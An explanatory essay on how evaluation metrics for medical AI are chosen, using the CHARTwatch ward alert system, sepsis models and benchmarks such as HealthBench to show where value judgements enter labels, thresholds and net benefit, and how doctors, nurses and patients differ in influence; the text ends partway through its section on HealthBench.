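# Choosing evaluation metrics for medical AI with doctors, nurses and patients

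## How medical AI is judged, and the standing of doctors, nurses and patients

Medical AI is software that learns patterns from health records, scans or text and uses them to predict an illness, suggest a diagnosis or answer a medical question. Hospitals, regulators and developers judge these systems largely by evaluation metrics, which are numbers that represent qualities people care about, such as catching an illness early or not wasting a nurse's time. Someone has to choose the quality, how to measure it and what score is good enough. Data scientists usually do the measuring, but each of these choices also determines whose concerns matter and how much. Doctors, nurses and patients encounter the same system in different roles and have unequal influence over how it is judged.

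### One ward alert system, from criterion to pass mark

Early warning scores flag hospital patients who may be about to get much worse. Both large academic hospitals and small community hospitals use them widely, according to *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support*, and the scores typically predict death or a move to intensive care within the next 12 to 48 hours. The National Early Warning Score, the first to spread widely, adds up points for seven vital signs, and a nurse can work it out without a computer. Many newer scores use machine learning, but they are not always better. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores across 362,926 patient encounters and found that the National Early Warning Score beat two of the three AI systems.

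CHARTwatch is a machine-learning score that St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto built for its general internal medicine ward and launched in 2020. Its evaluation criterion, meaning a quality that people want to judge the system on, is spotting deterioration early. According to Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024), the hospital asked patients, clinicians and managers to name the one thing they would want an AI to predict, and deterioration was among everyone's top priorities.

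Hospital databases don't record "deterioration" directly, so the criterion needs a label, which is the record or judgement that counts as the correct answer when someone scores the system. In *From compute to care*, Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022) used death in hospital or transfer to intensive care. To train the model, they also counted transfer to palliative care and to a small unit for sicker patients on the same ward. On test data from early 2020, 17% of the patients who triggered an alert went on to meet the narrower label, while 31% of the same patients met the wider one. In live use, the figures were 26% and 27%. Both labels also depend partly on what staff do. If an alert brings a doctor in time and the patient never needs intensive care, the alert counts as a false alarm.

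A metric turns the criterion into a number by a stated procedure. Two of them do most of the work for alert systems:

- sensitivity = correct alerts ÷ all patients who deteriorated
- share of alerts that are correct = correct alerts ÷ all alerts

Statisticians call the share of alerts that are correct the positive predictive value. Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2023), in *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*, tested a related model on 960 admissions to the same ward, of which 61 led to death or intensive care. The model caught about 37 of the 61, a sensitivity of 60%, and missed about 24. Its positive predictive value was 34%, so it raised roughly 70 false alarms alongside the 37 correct alerts. Accuracy would be useless here, since a system that never raised an alert would be correct for about 94% of these admissions.

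*Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* uses sensitivity to measure a warning score's benefit and the share of alerts that are correct to measure its burden. The C-statistic, also known as the AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates above one who does not. Developers often report it first. CHARTwatch had a C-statistic of 0.79 on test data and 0.76 in use, but a nurse could not work out from those figures how often to expect an alert by phone.

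That depends on the threshold, the level of predicted risk at which the system raises an alert. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, a study of another machine-learning score, moving from the moderate-risk threshold to the high-risk one raised the share of correct alerts from 9.0% to 14.2% but cut sensitivity from 51.8% to 38.6%. The higher threshold therefore gave fewer false alarms but missed more patients. Someone has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each case caught before any calculation can show which threshold is better. That decision sets the weight given to false alerts in net benefit, a score that subtracts weighted false alerts from correct ones.

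Doctors and nurses in Toronto said there should be no more than two false alarms for every true one. Taken literally, that means at least 33% of alerts should be correct. Verma and colleagues turned this into a target of 30%, and Pou-Prom and colleagues into one of 40%. In live use, 26 or 27% of alerts were correct, which is nearly three false alarms for each true one.

Whether that is good enough depends on the pass mark, the level a metric must reach before a hospital adopts a system or keeps it. The pass mark applies to the whole system, unlike the threshold, which applies to each patient. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a review of alerts for life-threatening infection, lists the minimum acceptable alarm performance among 22 decisions a hospital faces. St. Michael's kept CHARTwatch running even though it did not meet the clinicians' ratio, and Pou-Prom and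 colleagues call its performance strong, so the ratio seems to have been a guide for tuning rather than a pass mark. There were few alerts in any case, typically two a day for a ward of about 84 patients.

All these metrics describe predictions. The hospital later compared death rates before and after the launch and found that, excluding patients in palliative care, the rate fell from 2.1% to 1.6%. Global News reported that three comparison units without the tool showed no such change, and that the lead author still urged caution. Even if the whole drop is real, the model did not produce it alone. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* points out that the benefit of a warning system depends on how alerts reach staff and what staff do next.

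### What doctors, nurses and patients each see

CHARTwatch sends each alert to the medical team's phones, which residents (doctors in specialist training) usually carry, and to the phone of the charge nurse, who runs the shift. The alert prompts the doctor to consider the diagnosis and treatment of one of the team's 15 to 25 patients.

Nurses receive the alerts and do much of the work that follows. According to a nurse quoted by Unity Health Toronto, the team leader receives the alert and tells the patient's own nurse, who watches that patient closely and puts them ahead of the stable ones. Charge nurses also receive a list of every patient's risk group twice a day, and use it to match experienced nurses with the sickest patients. The bedside nurse has about four patients for twelve hours, so an extra round of checks on one leaves less time for the other three. Pou-Prom and colleagues measured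 part of this work by tracking how often staff took vital signs every four hours after an alert, as the protocol required. The weekly average rose from 65% in the first months to 74% in early 2022. They rightly present the rise as good adherence, but it also means more work for staff, and none of the measures they list treats that work as a drawback.

Patients do not receive the alert. They may feel breathless or sense that something has changed since the morning, and later they experience the consequences, which may include more frequent checks, a move to intensive care, or a conversation about palliative care that began with an automated email. Death and transfer to intensive care both count as the event to be predicted. Many patients would not weigh them equally, and some would rather die on the ward than go through intensive care.

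There is some direct evidence that clinicians and models each find sick patients the other misses. Verma and colleagues collected 3,374 predictions from nurses, residents and senior doctors about which of their own patients would die or need intensive care, and compared them with a model's predictions. Clinicians and the model agreed on only 11 of a typical 88 high-risk predictions. Of the patients flagged by both, 60% deteriorated, compared with 35% of those flagged only by the model and 27% of those flagged only by clinicians.

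Doctors, nurses and patients also differ within each group, though. On a score that combines sensitivity with the share of alerts that are correct, residents and senior doctors scored about the same (0.38 and 0.37) and nurses scored lower (0.27). A charge nurse, who allocates staff, has different reasons to want an alert than a bedside nurse, who has to act on it. Patients differ at least as much. Someone who has had diabetes for twenty years knows their illness in a way that someone who arrived last night with pneumonia does not, and a carer may notice things that both the patient and the nurse miss.

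### Agenda, credibility and decision

Differences in what people see would matter less if everyone had an equal chance to shape the metric. Power asymmetry is a lasting difference in who sets the agenda, who has credibility and who decides.

Much of the best writing on this comes from medicine before AI. Greenhalgh, Snow and colleagues (2015), in *Six ‘biases’ against patients and carers in evidence-based medicine*, write as patients and carers as well as academics about the movement to base care on research findings. They argue that it:

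- gives patients little input into research
- ranks personal experience low as evidence
- mistakes decision tools for patient-centred care
- neglects power imbalances that silence patients
- looks too much at the consultation and too little at life outside it
- studies people who reach care and forgets those who do not

Their paper illustrates its argument with cases and does not measure how common each problem is. They blame the field's methods and assumptions, and say that many of its practitioners are committed to patients.

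The clearest example of agenda-setting that Greenhalgh and colleagues give is a clinical trial that ran from 1983 to 1993 and involved no AI. It compared intensive with conventional treatment of type 1 diabetes. Intensive treatment reduced damage to small blood vessels but tripled the rate of severe hypoglycaemia, in which blood sugar falls low enough to cause confusion, seizures or coma. The researchers classed hypoglycaemia as a minor complication and concluded that the benefit was well worth the added risk. Nobody with diabetes had helped to design or oversee the trial. In 2008 a British payment scheme began rewarding family doctors for hitting a tight blood-sugar target based partly on this evidence. Greenhalgh and colleagues think it possible, "though by no means certain", that earlier attention to patients' priorities would have prevented the policy. In AI too, whoever defines the outcomes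 has already done much of the weighing of benefits against harms before any results come in. CHARTwatch is a much milder example, in which the project team drew up the short list of events that the AI might predict before consulting the ward's doctors, the administrators and three patient and family advisers.

Patients who are included in a discussion may still not be believed. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term testimonial injustice for cases where a listener gives a speaker's word less credit than it deserves because of prejudice about who the speaker is. It is one form of epistemic injustice, which covers the ways people are wronged as knowers. Greenhalgh and colleagues apply the wider term to patients. They cite people on antidepressants who reported an "electric head feeling" and were ignored for years because the sensation fitted no existing category of side effect. They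 also cite people with diabetes who learned to hide their expertise to avoid annoying their doctors.

Giving one group's judgment less weight is not always unjust. If nurses on one ward predict intensive care transfers less accurately than doctors, it is defensible to give their forecasts somewhat less weight on that question. It would not be defensible to do the same on a question such as how many false alarms staff can handle in a shift, because nurses are the ones who know the answer.

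Hospital rank also affects what people say. In 1967 the psychiatrist Leonard Stein described a "doctor–nurse game" in which nurses make recommendations indirectly so that they appear to be the doctor's idea. Four decades later Ingrid Nembhard and Amy Edmondson surveyed staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units. People in higher-status professions felt safer raising problems and admitting mistakes than those below them, and the gap was smaller where leaders openly invited and valued others' contributions. Neither work concerned AI or choosing metrics, but the habit probably persists when the same people meet to choose a threshold, so a nurse's silence in such a meeting is weak evidence of agreement. Delphi surveys, which question participants anonymously over several rounds, are one attempt to avoid this problem.

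A few people can keep the power to decide even after everyone has spoken and been believed. Psychiatry is the starkest example, because a doctor there can, with other professionals, detain a patient and impose treatment. In AI projects, the power more often comes from a seat on a committee. The committee that refined the response to CHARTwatch alerts and monitored the model's performance included doctors and nurses from three specialties, the chief resident, an informatics specialist and the lead data scientist. Pou-Prom and colleagues list no patient among its members.

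### From being informed to holding a decision

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, described a ladder of citizen participation with eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, amount to no participation. Arnstein grouped the next three (informing, consultation and placation) as tokenism, in which people get a hearing or a seat without any assurance that what they say can change the outcome. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

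Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, adapted the idea to AI with a range that runs from consulting people to empowering them. They suggest asking of any project why it needs participation, what is open to discussion, who takes part, in what form, and how power is distributed. The form matters because a team can poll patients, average the answers and still decide alone how to turn "don't miss sick people" into a label and a threshold. Delgado and colleagues found, from 56 publications and 12 interviews, that project owners often decided who counted as a stakeholder and what role each one played. Some public bodies had a legal mandate to use an AI tool, so participants could discuss how to use it but not whether to.

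Two surveys seem to disagree about how much influence participants have in real projects. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, catalogued 131 participatory AI projects from many sectors and classed 39 as community-led, 26 as co-design (the people affected help make decisions) and only 6 as public consultation. Baines, Bradwell and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful patient and public involvement in digital health innovation, implementation and evaluation*, reviewed 433 articles and found patients mostly in late, passive roles such as usability testing, where they could change little. When patients join late, according to the review, others have already chosen the evaluation criteria. The surveys probably differ because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, and he warns against reading the counts as a picture of the whole field.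 For health technology, the review by Baines and colleagues is the better guide, although its searches ended in 2020 and cover apps and websites far more than AI. It also found more than 133 terms for involvement, few of them defined, so the word "codesign" in a paper's title is weak evidence of how much influence participants had.

The patients in the CHARTwatch project stood at consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Their part could still matter, as the hospital did build what they and the clinicians had ranked near the top. The highest rung is also not always the right one. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees called full participation in every decision "an absurd argument", because the participants would have no life left to live, and Greenhalgh and colleagues concede that sick people often want someone trained to decide for them. But it is easier to involve patients in choosing a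 metric than in a bedside emergency, because the choice comes months before any particular patient falls ill and a hospital can ask people who are well enough to argue.

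## Where value judgements enter a performance metric

Before a hospital can score an alert system, it must choose at least six things: an outcome, a label to stand for that outcome, a threshold for alerts, a weight for each kind of error, the groups of patients to report separately, and an alternative to compare the system with. Data can only partly settle each choice.

| Choice | What data can settle | What someone has to judge |
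|---|---|---|
| Outcome | How often it happens, and whether a convenient stand-in tracks it | Which results of care matter most |
| Label | Who meets a given definition, and how well the model predicts it | Which definition suits the purpose |
| Threshold | How many correct and false alerts each level produces | How much risk justifies acting |
| Weights | How many errors of each kind occur | How bad a missed case is next to a false alert |
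| Subgroups | Whether performance differs between groups | Which groups to check, and how large a gap is tolerable |
| Comparator | Which option scores higher | Which alternatives deserve a comparison |

### Outcome and label

In clinical research, a patient-important outcome is one that reflects how a patient feels, functions or survives. *Outcomes in Registered, Ongoing Randomized Controlled Trials of Patient Education* uses this definition and gives pain, quality of life and clinical events as examples. High blood pressure does not qualify, because patients don't usually notice it. It is a surrogate, a measurement researchers use in place of an outcome (here, stroke) because the two are correlated. Surrogates are usually cheaper and quicker to measure, but a treatment can improve a surrogate and still be bad for patients. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for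 patients* gives the example of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that lowered blood glucose in a well-run trial but that the European Union later withdrew.

Outcomes called patient-important are not always chosen by patients. Kersting, Kneer and Barzel (2020), in *Patient-relevant outcomes*, reviewed 44 articles that described their outcomes this way, using 35 different terms. Sixteen articles justified the choice by the opinions of patients or experts, and 13 gave no justification. A Dutch heart-care programme chose its "patient-relevant" outcomes by polling only experts. In one survey that Kersting and colleagues list, people with diabetes ranked kidney failure, stroke, heart attack, blindness and even blood-sugar control (a textbook surrogate outcome) above death.

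By this definition, the CHARTwatch label combines death, which is a patient-important outcome, with transfer to intensive care, which describes where a patient is rather than how they feel or function. Many AI studies measure neither. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, found ten studies of AI tools in routine use. Only two, both trials, measured patient-important outcomes, and neither showed a benefit. None of the 20 studies in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* measured patients' health afterwards, although two enrolled more than 25,000 people each. One reason is that outcomes such as amputation, vision loss and quality of life need long trials, which fit poorly into the usual cycle of AI development, as Khan, Sauve and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical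 Artificial Intelligence*.

Even when everyone agrees on the outcome, the label can change the score a great deal. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a sepsis model from the health-records company Epic silently over 198,494 hospital visits and scored it against three established definitions. The AUC was:

- 0.94 under the definition behind US hospital quality reports, which 1.2% of visits met
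- 0.89 under the definition most common in research, which 2.9% of visits met
- 0.85 under the definition designed for public health surveillance, which 2.0% of visits met

The hospitals had trained the model on the research definition, and it performed best on that definition when judged by a measure combining sensitivity and the share of alerts that were correct. The ranking of the labels therefore depends on the metric. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* compared three interpretations of the research definition and found that switching between them changed the AUC by up to 6%, slightly more than switching between three types of model did.

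Each of these scores is correct for a different target, and a hospital that wants antibiotics to reach people sooner has reason to choose a different target from one that wants to track national trends. A label can also be unfair in itself. Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026) warn in *Moving beyond the benchmarks* that measuring severity of illness by past healthcare use underestimates the needs of people who have trouble getting care. Sometimes the patient's own report can serve as the label, as in a study of knee pain.

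Someone also has to decide what counts as one prediction. Epic's sepsis model produces a new score for each patient every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports two evaluations of it on 31,951 hospital stays. Counting each stay once, by its highest score, gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Checking the predictions hour by hour gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. Part of this gap comes from a flaw in the once-per-stay method, which takes the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who develop it but from the whole stay for everyone else. The rest comes from a choice of viewpoint. A manager may want to know whether the model ever flagged a sick patient, while the staff who answer the alerts experience something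 closer to the hourly count.

### Threshold and weights

Facts and values are hardest to separate in the threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If a heart attack and the side effect are equally bad, the drug is worth taking for people whose risk of a heart attack is at least 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. The threshold falls to 5% if the drug turns out to be twice as effective, or if patients consider the side effect half as bad as a heart attack. A trial could establish how effective the drug is, but not how bad the side effect is relative to a heart attack.

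Net benefit makes this judgement explicit. The formula is:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1−p)

TP is the number of correct alerts (true positives), FP is the number of false ones, N is the number of patients, and p is the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which someone would want to act. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a doctor is willing to do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, so p is 10%. Nine of the ten biopsies are unnecessary, so the doctor considers finding one cancer worth nine unnecessary biopsies, and p/(1−p) is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth.

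At a risk of exactly p, acting and not acting are equally attractive, so the chance of helping times the benefit, p × B, equals the chance of acting needlessly times the harm, (1−p) × H. Rearranging gives H/B = p/(1−p). The choice of p therefore determines how many false alerts are worth one correct one.

Suppose a hospital has tried two alert rules on the same 1,000 patients. Both rules are fixed, so changing p changes only the weight given to each false alert, not which patients trigger an alert.

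| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 40 | 30 |
| False alerts | 160 | 40 |
| Net benefit at p = 5% (19 false alerts are worth one catch) | **0.0316** | 0.0279 |
| Net benefit at p = 10% (9 false alerts are worth one catch) | 0.0222 | **0.0256** |

For rule A at 5%, the calculation is 0.040 − 0.160 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.0316. This is equivalent to about 32 correct alerts per 1,000 patients with no false ones. Rule A scores higher at 5% and rule B at 10%, although the patients, the model and the alerts have not changed.

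Rule A catches 10 more patients than rule B and raises 120 more false alerts, or 12 for each extra patient caught. The two rules tie when catching one more patient is worth exactly 12 false alerts, which happens at p = 1/13, or about 7.7%. People should prefer A if they would accept more than 12 false alerts to catch one more patient, and B if they would accept fewer.

The average number of false alerts per correct one can mislead. A nurse who would accept five false alerts for each correct one might find Rule A acceptable because it raises only four. At that exchange rate, Rule A scores 0.008, better than the zero for no alerts, but Rule B scores 0.022. The Toronto clinicians' limit of two false alarms for every true one was also an average, so we cannot infer from it how many they would have accepted to catch one more patient.

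Doctors disagree widely about the threshold p. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is cancerous, which helps decide how extensive the surgery should be. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a doctor accepts 19 unnecessary major operations for each necessary one, compared with 1.5 at 40%. Van Calster and colleagues add that the right threshold may vary with the patient's preferences, the health system and the individual clinician.

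Data scientists sometimes avoid the question by using a statistic to set the threshold. A common choice is the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, where specificity is the share of healthy patients who trigger no alert. Maximising it gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. When 2.9% of patients have sepsis, as under the research definition above, that means accepting about 33 more false alerts to catch one more case. Few people would choose that trade-off if asked directly, even though equal weighting sounds neutral.

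Other metrics contain exchange rates too. Accuracy counts every error the same, so one false alert cancels one correct alert. If 60 of the 1,000 patients deteriorate, rule A is 82% accurate and rule B 93%. A system that never raised an alert would beat both, as in Toronto, because it would be 94% accurate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) grants that accuracy offers a form of neutrality but argues that it obscures how unequal the harms from different errors are in medicine. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. It found that accuracy was still the most common metric at the two general conferences, while papers at the health conference favoured the AUC.

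Experts disagree about whether the AUC has the same problem. The *Consequentialist Critique* builds on a result by the statistician David Hand, who showed that the AUC averages over many thresholds and that the model's own scores determine how much each threshold counts. The weight given to a missed cancer relative to a false alarm therefore depends on the model being evaluated. Van Calster and colleagues reply to critics of the AUC that it was never meant to reflect the consequences of errors and is a sound measure of how well a model ranks patients. Both sides are right, but about different uses. The AUC is factual as a description of ranking, but a hospital that buys whichever model has the highest AUC has accepted a weighting of missed cancers against false alarms without seeing it.

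### Subgroups and comparator

A system can perform well on average but badly for a particular group, and researchers tend to check for this using the same few characteristics. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Ninety per cent compared demographic groups, mostly by sex or race, and none looked at disability.

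The researchers then interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford's hospitals and found 11 more groups to worry about. A clinician named patients on dialysis, whose laboratory results fluctuate. A patient named people with limited English, who may not understand which medicines to collect after leaving hospital and so may be readmitted for reasons that a readmission model cannot detect. None of the 73 studies had examined people with limited English. The interviews took place in one health system and mostly identified possible problems without measuring them, but at this stage an evaluation team needs a list of groups to check.

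The sepsis results show why the list matters. Under the research definition, Dutta and colleagues report similar AUCs for women (0.90) and men (0.88), but the AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, against 0.89 overall. About two thirds of all visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and most of them were probably easy to rank as low risk. A hospital that wanted the model for its wards would learn more from the breakdown by type of visit than from the one by sex.

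The choice of comparator can change the conclusion in the same way. Net benefit has two built-in comparators, acting on everyone and acting on no one. If 60 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, an alert for every patient would score 0.0105 at p = 5%, well below both rules, and −0.0444 at p = 10%, which is worse than having no alerts.

In practice, the alternatives to an AI tool vary. Jain and colleagues describe a trial of an AI marker that searches health records for signs of dementia. With the marker alone, 10.3% of patients received a new diagnosis, compared with 12.4% under usual care, a difference that could easily be chance. When clinics combined the marker with a questionnaire for patients, the figure rose to 15.4%. If the trial had compared only the combination with usual care, the AI would have looked like a success. No arm tested the questionnaire alone, so the trial cannot show whether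 the marker added anything to it. A ward could likewise compare an alert system with paying for another nurse on the night shift, but someone involved in choosing the metrics has to propose that comparison.

### What one exchange rate hides

In the prostate example, one man bears both harms. If the doctor skips the biopsy, the man may die of an undetected cancer, and if the biopsy is unnecessary, he suffers pain and risks infection. His exchange rate weighs one harm to himself against another. On a ward, nurses bear most of the burden of false alerts and patients bear most of the harm from missed cases, so the exchange rate weighs harms to different people.

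Suppose that each false alert takes a nurse 20 minutes of extra checks. Moving from rule B to rule A then adds 40 hours of nursing time per 1,000 patients, and 10 more patients get help early. Net benefit would be the same whether those 40 hours were spread across a whole hospital or fell on one understaffed ward at night. The extra work would fall mostly on nurses and the added safety would go mostly to patients, although patients also lose sleep to needless checks and get less attention when their nurse is busy elsewhere, and nurses suffer when a patient deteriorates unnoticed.

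The older form of the equation, which *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces to the philosopher Charles Peirce, had separate terms for the profit of a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one. Net benefit combines them into a single ratio. This is convenient because usually nobody can measure either term, but the ratio doesn't show whose profit and whose loss it compares. In practice, doctors supply the ratio. Vickers and colleagues define "preference" as how doctors value different outcomes for a given patient, often after talking to that patient. This definition leaves out nurses, which is reasonable for a biopsy but not for a ward alert.

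Averaging everyone's answers doesn't solve the problem either. If nurses would accept 8 false alerts for one more catch and patients would accept 20, the average is 14. That is above 12, where the two rules tie, so rule A wins. But the same answers written as threshold probabilities are 11.1% and 4.8%. These average 7.9%, above the tie at 7.7%, so rule B wins. The result depends on how the answers are expressed, even though the preferences are the same, which is one reason the rules for combining votes matter. Reporting false alerts per shift and missed patients separately, alongside any combined score, also helps each group see what it would be accepting.

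### The argument for shared choice

The case for bringing nurses and patients into these decisions rests on three premises:

1. Performance metrics contain value choices.
2. Those choices distribute benefits and burdens among people.
3. People who bear the benefits and burdens of a choice should have a say in it.

If all three are true, doctors, nurses and patients should have a say in choosing the metrics.

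The six choices above support the first premise, and Bielick and colleagues write, "Evaluation is never value-neutral." How much this matters varies by case. A rule C with 40 correct alerts and 40 false ones would beat both A and B at any exchange rate, so the hospital could adopt it without asking anyone about p. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and colleagues explain, can reveal this situation by plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds. If one model is best across the whole reasonable range, disagreement within that range doesn't affect which model to choose. Someone still has to decide which thresholds are reasonable, and Van Calster and colleagues suggest consulting medical experts.

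The second premise is factual, and its strength also depends on the case. The burden on nurses is modest at two alerts a day, as in Toronto, but would be much heavier with 24 false alerts for every true one. Studies often don't measure this burden. Of the 54 studies in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, 34 reported only clinical outcomes, not effects on the organisation or its staff.

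The third premise is a moral claim, and there are two reasons to accept it. The first is that doctors, nurses and patients have relevant knowledge, such as how disruptive an alert is to a nurse at four in the morning or what patients fear. The second is that it is unfair to impose burdens on people through a decision they had no part in. A good survey could supply the knowledge, but it would not make the decision fair if the hospital then ignored the results. The fairness reason also applies to managers and taxpayers, who bear burdens too.

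The argument supports only a "say", without determining whether that means a survey answer, a vote or a veto. Bielick and colleagues want much more, including real authority over evaluation criteria and community boards that can veto updates to a model. Justifying these demands would require a further argument that consultation is not enough, and the power differences described earlier provide part of it.

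Most patients, and many nurses, lack the expertise to choose between the AUC and the Youden index, but they can answer a question such as "How many patients should a nurse check needlessly to catch one more who is getting worse?" A statistician can then turn the answer into p. *What outcomes should be evaluated in critically ill patients?* proposes a similar division of labour for clinical trials, in which doctors and researchers advise on technical matters and patients help choose the outcomes. Some researchers lack technical expertise too. Vickers and colleagues recall researchers who presented decision curves at meetings and then admitted that they did not understand them. Lack of expertise does matter when people choose a threshold, because a sensible answer depends on how well the treatment works. People need to hear that evidence before they give a number, and a badly briefed panel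 could do worse than a well-informed doctor.

A more serious worry is that the participants won't be representative. Three patient advisers cannot speak for everyone who will pass through a ward, and people with time to attend meetings are probably healthier and better educated than most patients. The doctors who decide now aren't representative either, since their thresholds range from 5% to 40%, but that doesn't make the advisers' opinions more typical. How much this matters depends on the task. One patient was enough to point out that people with limited English might fare badly, and the point would stand however unusual that patient was. But an exchange rate is an estimate of what many people would accept, so a hospital needs a larger and more varied sample to set one. It could use a choice experiment, which infers people's priorities from the options they pick.

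A panel can vote on whether 12 false alerts are too many for one extra catch, but whether rule A produces that many is a factual question and should not be put to a vote. Some choices, such as how to define sepsis, involve both biology and value judgements. A group that dislikes a poor result could pick whichever definition makes the model look best. Experts choosing alone could do the same, and outsiders would find it harder to notice. A hospital can guard against this by choosing the definition before anyone sees the scores, or by publishing the results under every seriously proposed definition.

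## Reviews of who wrote the criteria now in use

Two published counts suggest that patients have had almost no part in choosing evaluation criteria for medical AI, although neither source paper recorded who wrote the criteria. Only 21 of about 10,880 papers on healthcare AI reported any community involvement. Of 86 studies of AI for taking medical histories and sorting patients by urgency, 83 gave the researchers' perspective and one gave the patients'.

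### Where the two figures come from

The first figure comes from *Community-engaged artificial intelligence research* (Loftus, Balch and colleagues, 2024), which searched three medical databases up to January 2023 for papers with "community" or "rural" in the title or abstract, along with some form of "engage" or "involve". The search found 86 papers, or 45 without duplicates, and 21 of those qualified. A broader search for any healthcare AI paper returned 20,791 records. The reviewers estimated that about 10,880 of these were unique by assuming the same proportion of duplicates as in the smaller search (20,791 × 45/86). Nobody read the 10,000 or so papers that only the broader search found.

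This review defines "community" as anywhere outside an academic hospital, and taking data from such a place was enough to count as involvement. All 21 papers qualified that way. One analysed 158,714 Twitter posts by US state health insurance agencies and the companies they work with, and several others recruited healthy volunteers as a comparison group. Only one project, which built a model to detect likely child abuse from medical notes, involved people from the community in its design. They were community paediatricians and county child protection staff, and the review mentions no patients or parents.

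Of the 21 studies that Bielick and colleagues cite as having "any amount of community involvement", 20 reported only using people's data, so the phrase overstates how many projects gave communities a voice. The review may also have missed involvement in the other studies, because it would not have counted a project that consulted patients inside a teaching hospital. Its method would have missed the CHARTwatch advisers, for example. The figure of 0.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how often patients take part, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

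The second figure comes from Siira, Johansson and Nygren (2025), in *Mapping and Summarizing the Research on AI Systems*, who reviewed studies published between 2000 and September 2022. For each study they noted whose view of the AI system it described. Three studies went beyond the researchers' own view:

- one collected ratings from patients, doctors and ten nurses in an emergency department
- one explored how triage nurses worked with an AI tool
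- one tested a system's usability with members of the public

Patients were far more common as data. In 70 of the 86 studies, the sample consisted of patients or their records.

A study can describe people's views without letting them choose the criteria, though. The patients in the emergency department rated the system's usability and interface, but researchers could have written the questionnaire without them. Researchers could also report their own views using criteria that patients had helped to choose. Of the 86 studies, 76 were about building or validating a system. At that stage there is often nothing yet for a patient to try, but it is also when someone picks the outcome and the label.

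Both reviews were limited to what papers reported, and medical AI researchers have often not been required to report patient involvement. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for prediction models, researchers should describe any patient and public involvement or state that there was none. Both reviews' searches ended before the guideline was published.

Bielick and colleagues also cite a systematic review in which 30% of AI implementation studies meaningfully involved patients or community members in designing the evaluation. Most of the gap between this and the 0.2% figure probably arises because the two figures cover different sets of studies, and studies of putting a system into use are a small and unusual part of the literature. The 30% figure is more relevant to who chooses criteria, although it depends heavily on what the reviewers accepted as "meaningful". Only a minority of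 studies seem to involve patients in evaluation, but nobody has a good estimate of how small that minority is.

### Who wrote four influential instruments

Individual instruments are better evidence, because their makers usually say who took part and publish at least some of the criteria. In HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, AI models respond to health conversations and another model marks the responses against a rubric, a written list of points to look for. OpenAI followed it in 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which tests AI on clinicians' work. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford, brings together 35 tests covering 121 medical tasks. *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (Yeh, Shih and colleagues, 2026) lists criteria for judging AI advice in intensive care.

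| Instrument | Doctors | Nurses | Patients | Their part | Vote on the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 | None listed | None listed | Wrote the rubrics | Not a panel vote, though one subset carries the label "consensus" |
| HealthBench Professional | Three or more per example | None listed | None listed | Wrote and settled the rubrics in three phases | Adjudication among the doctors |
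| MedHELM | 29 clinicians, listed by medical specialty | None listed | None listed | Commented on a draft list of tasks | None |
| IMPACT | 43 of 58 panellists | 3 | 0 | Reviewed a draft, after which 42 panellists voted | One round, 70% needed |

Other benchmarks look similar. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 medical benchmarks, notes who validated each one. For three more benchmarks from 2025, it lists the validators as clinicians, medical experts and expert reviewers.

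### HealthBench and its successors

HealthBench took a year to compile and involved doctors from 60 countries, according to *TheraAgent* (2026), a paper that uses the dataset. The dataset has about 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or roughly ten per conversation. A response's score is the points it earns divided by the points available. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* lists five categories of criteria: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, understanding of context and following instructions.

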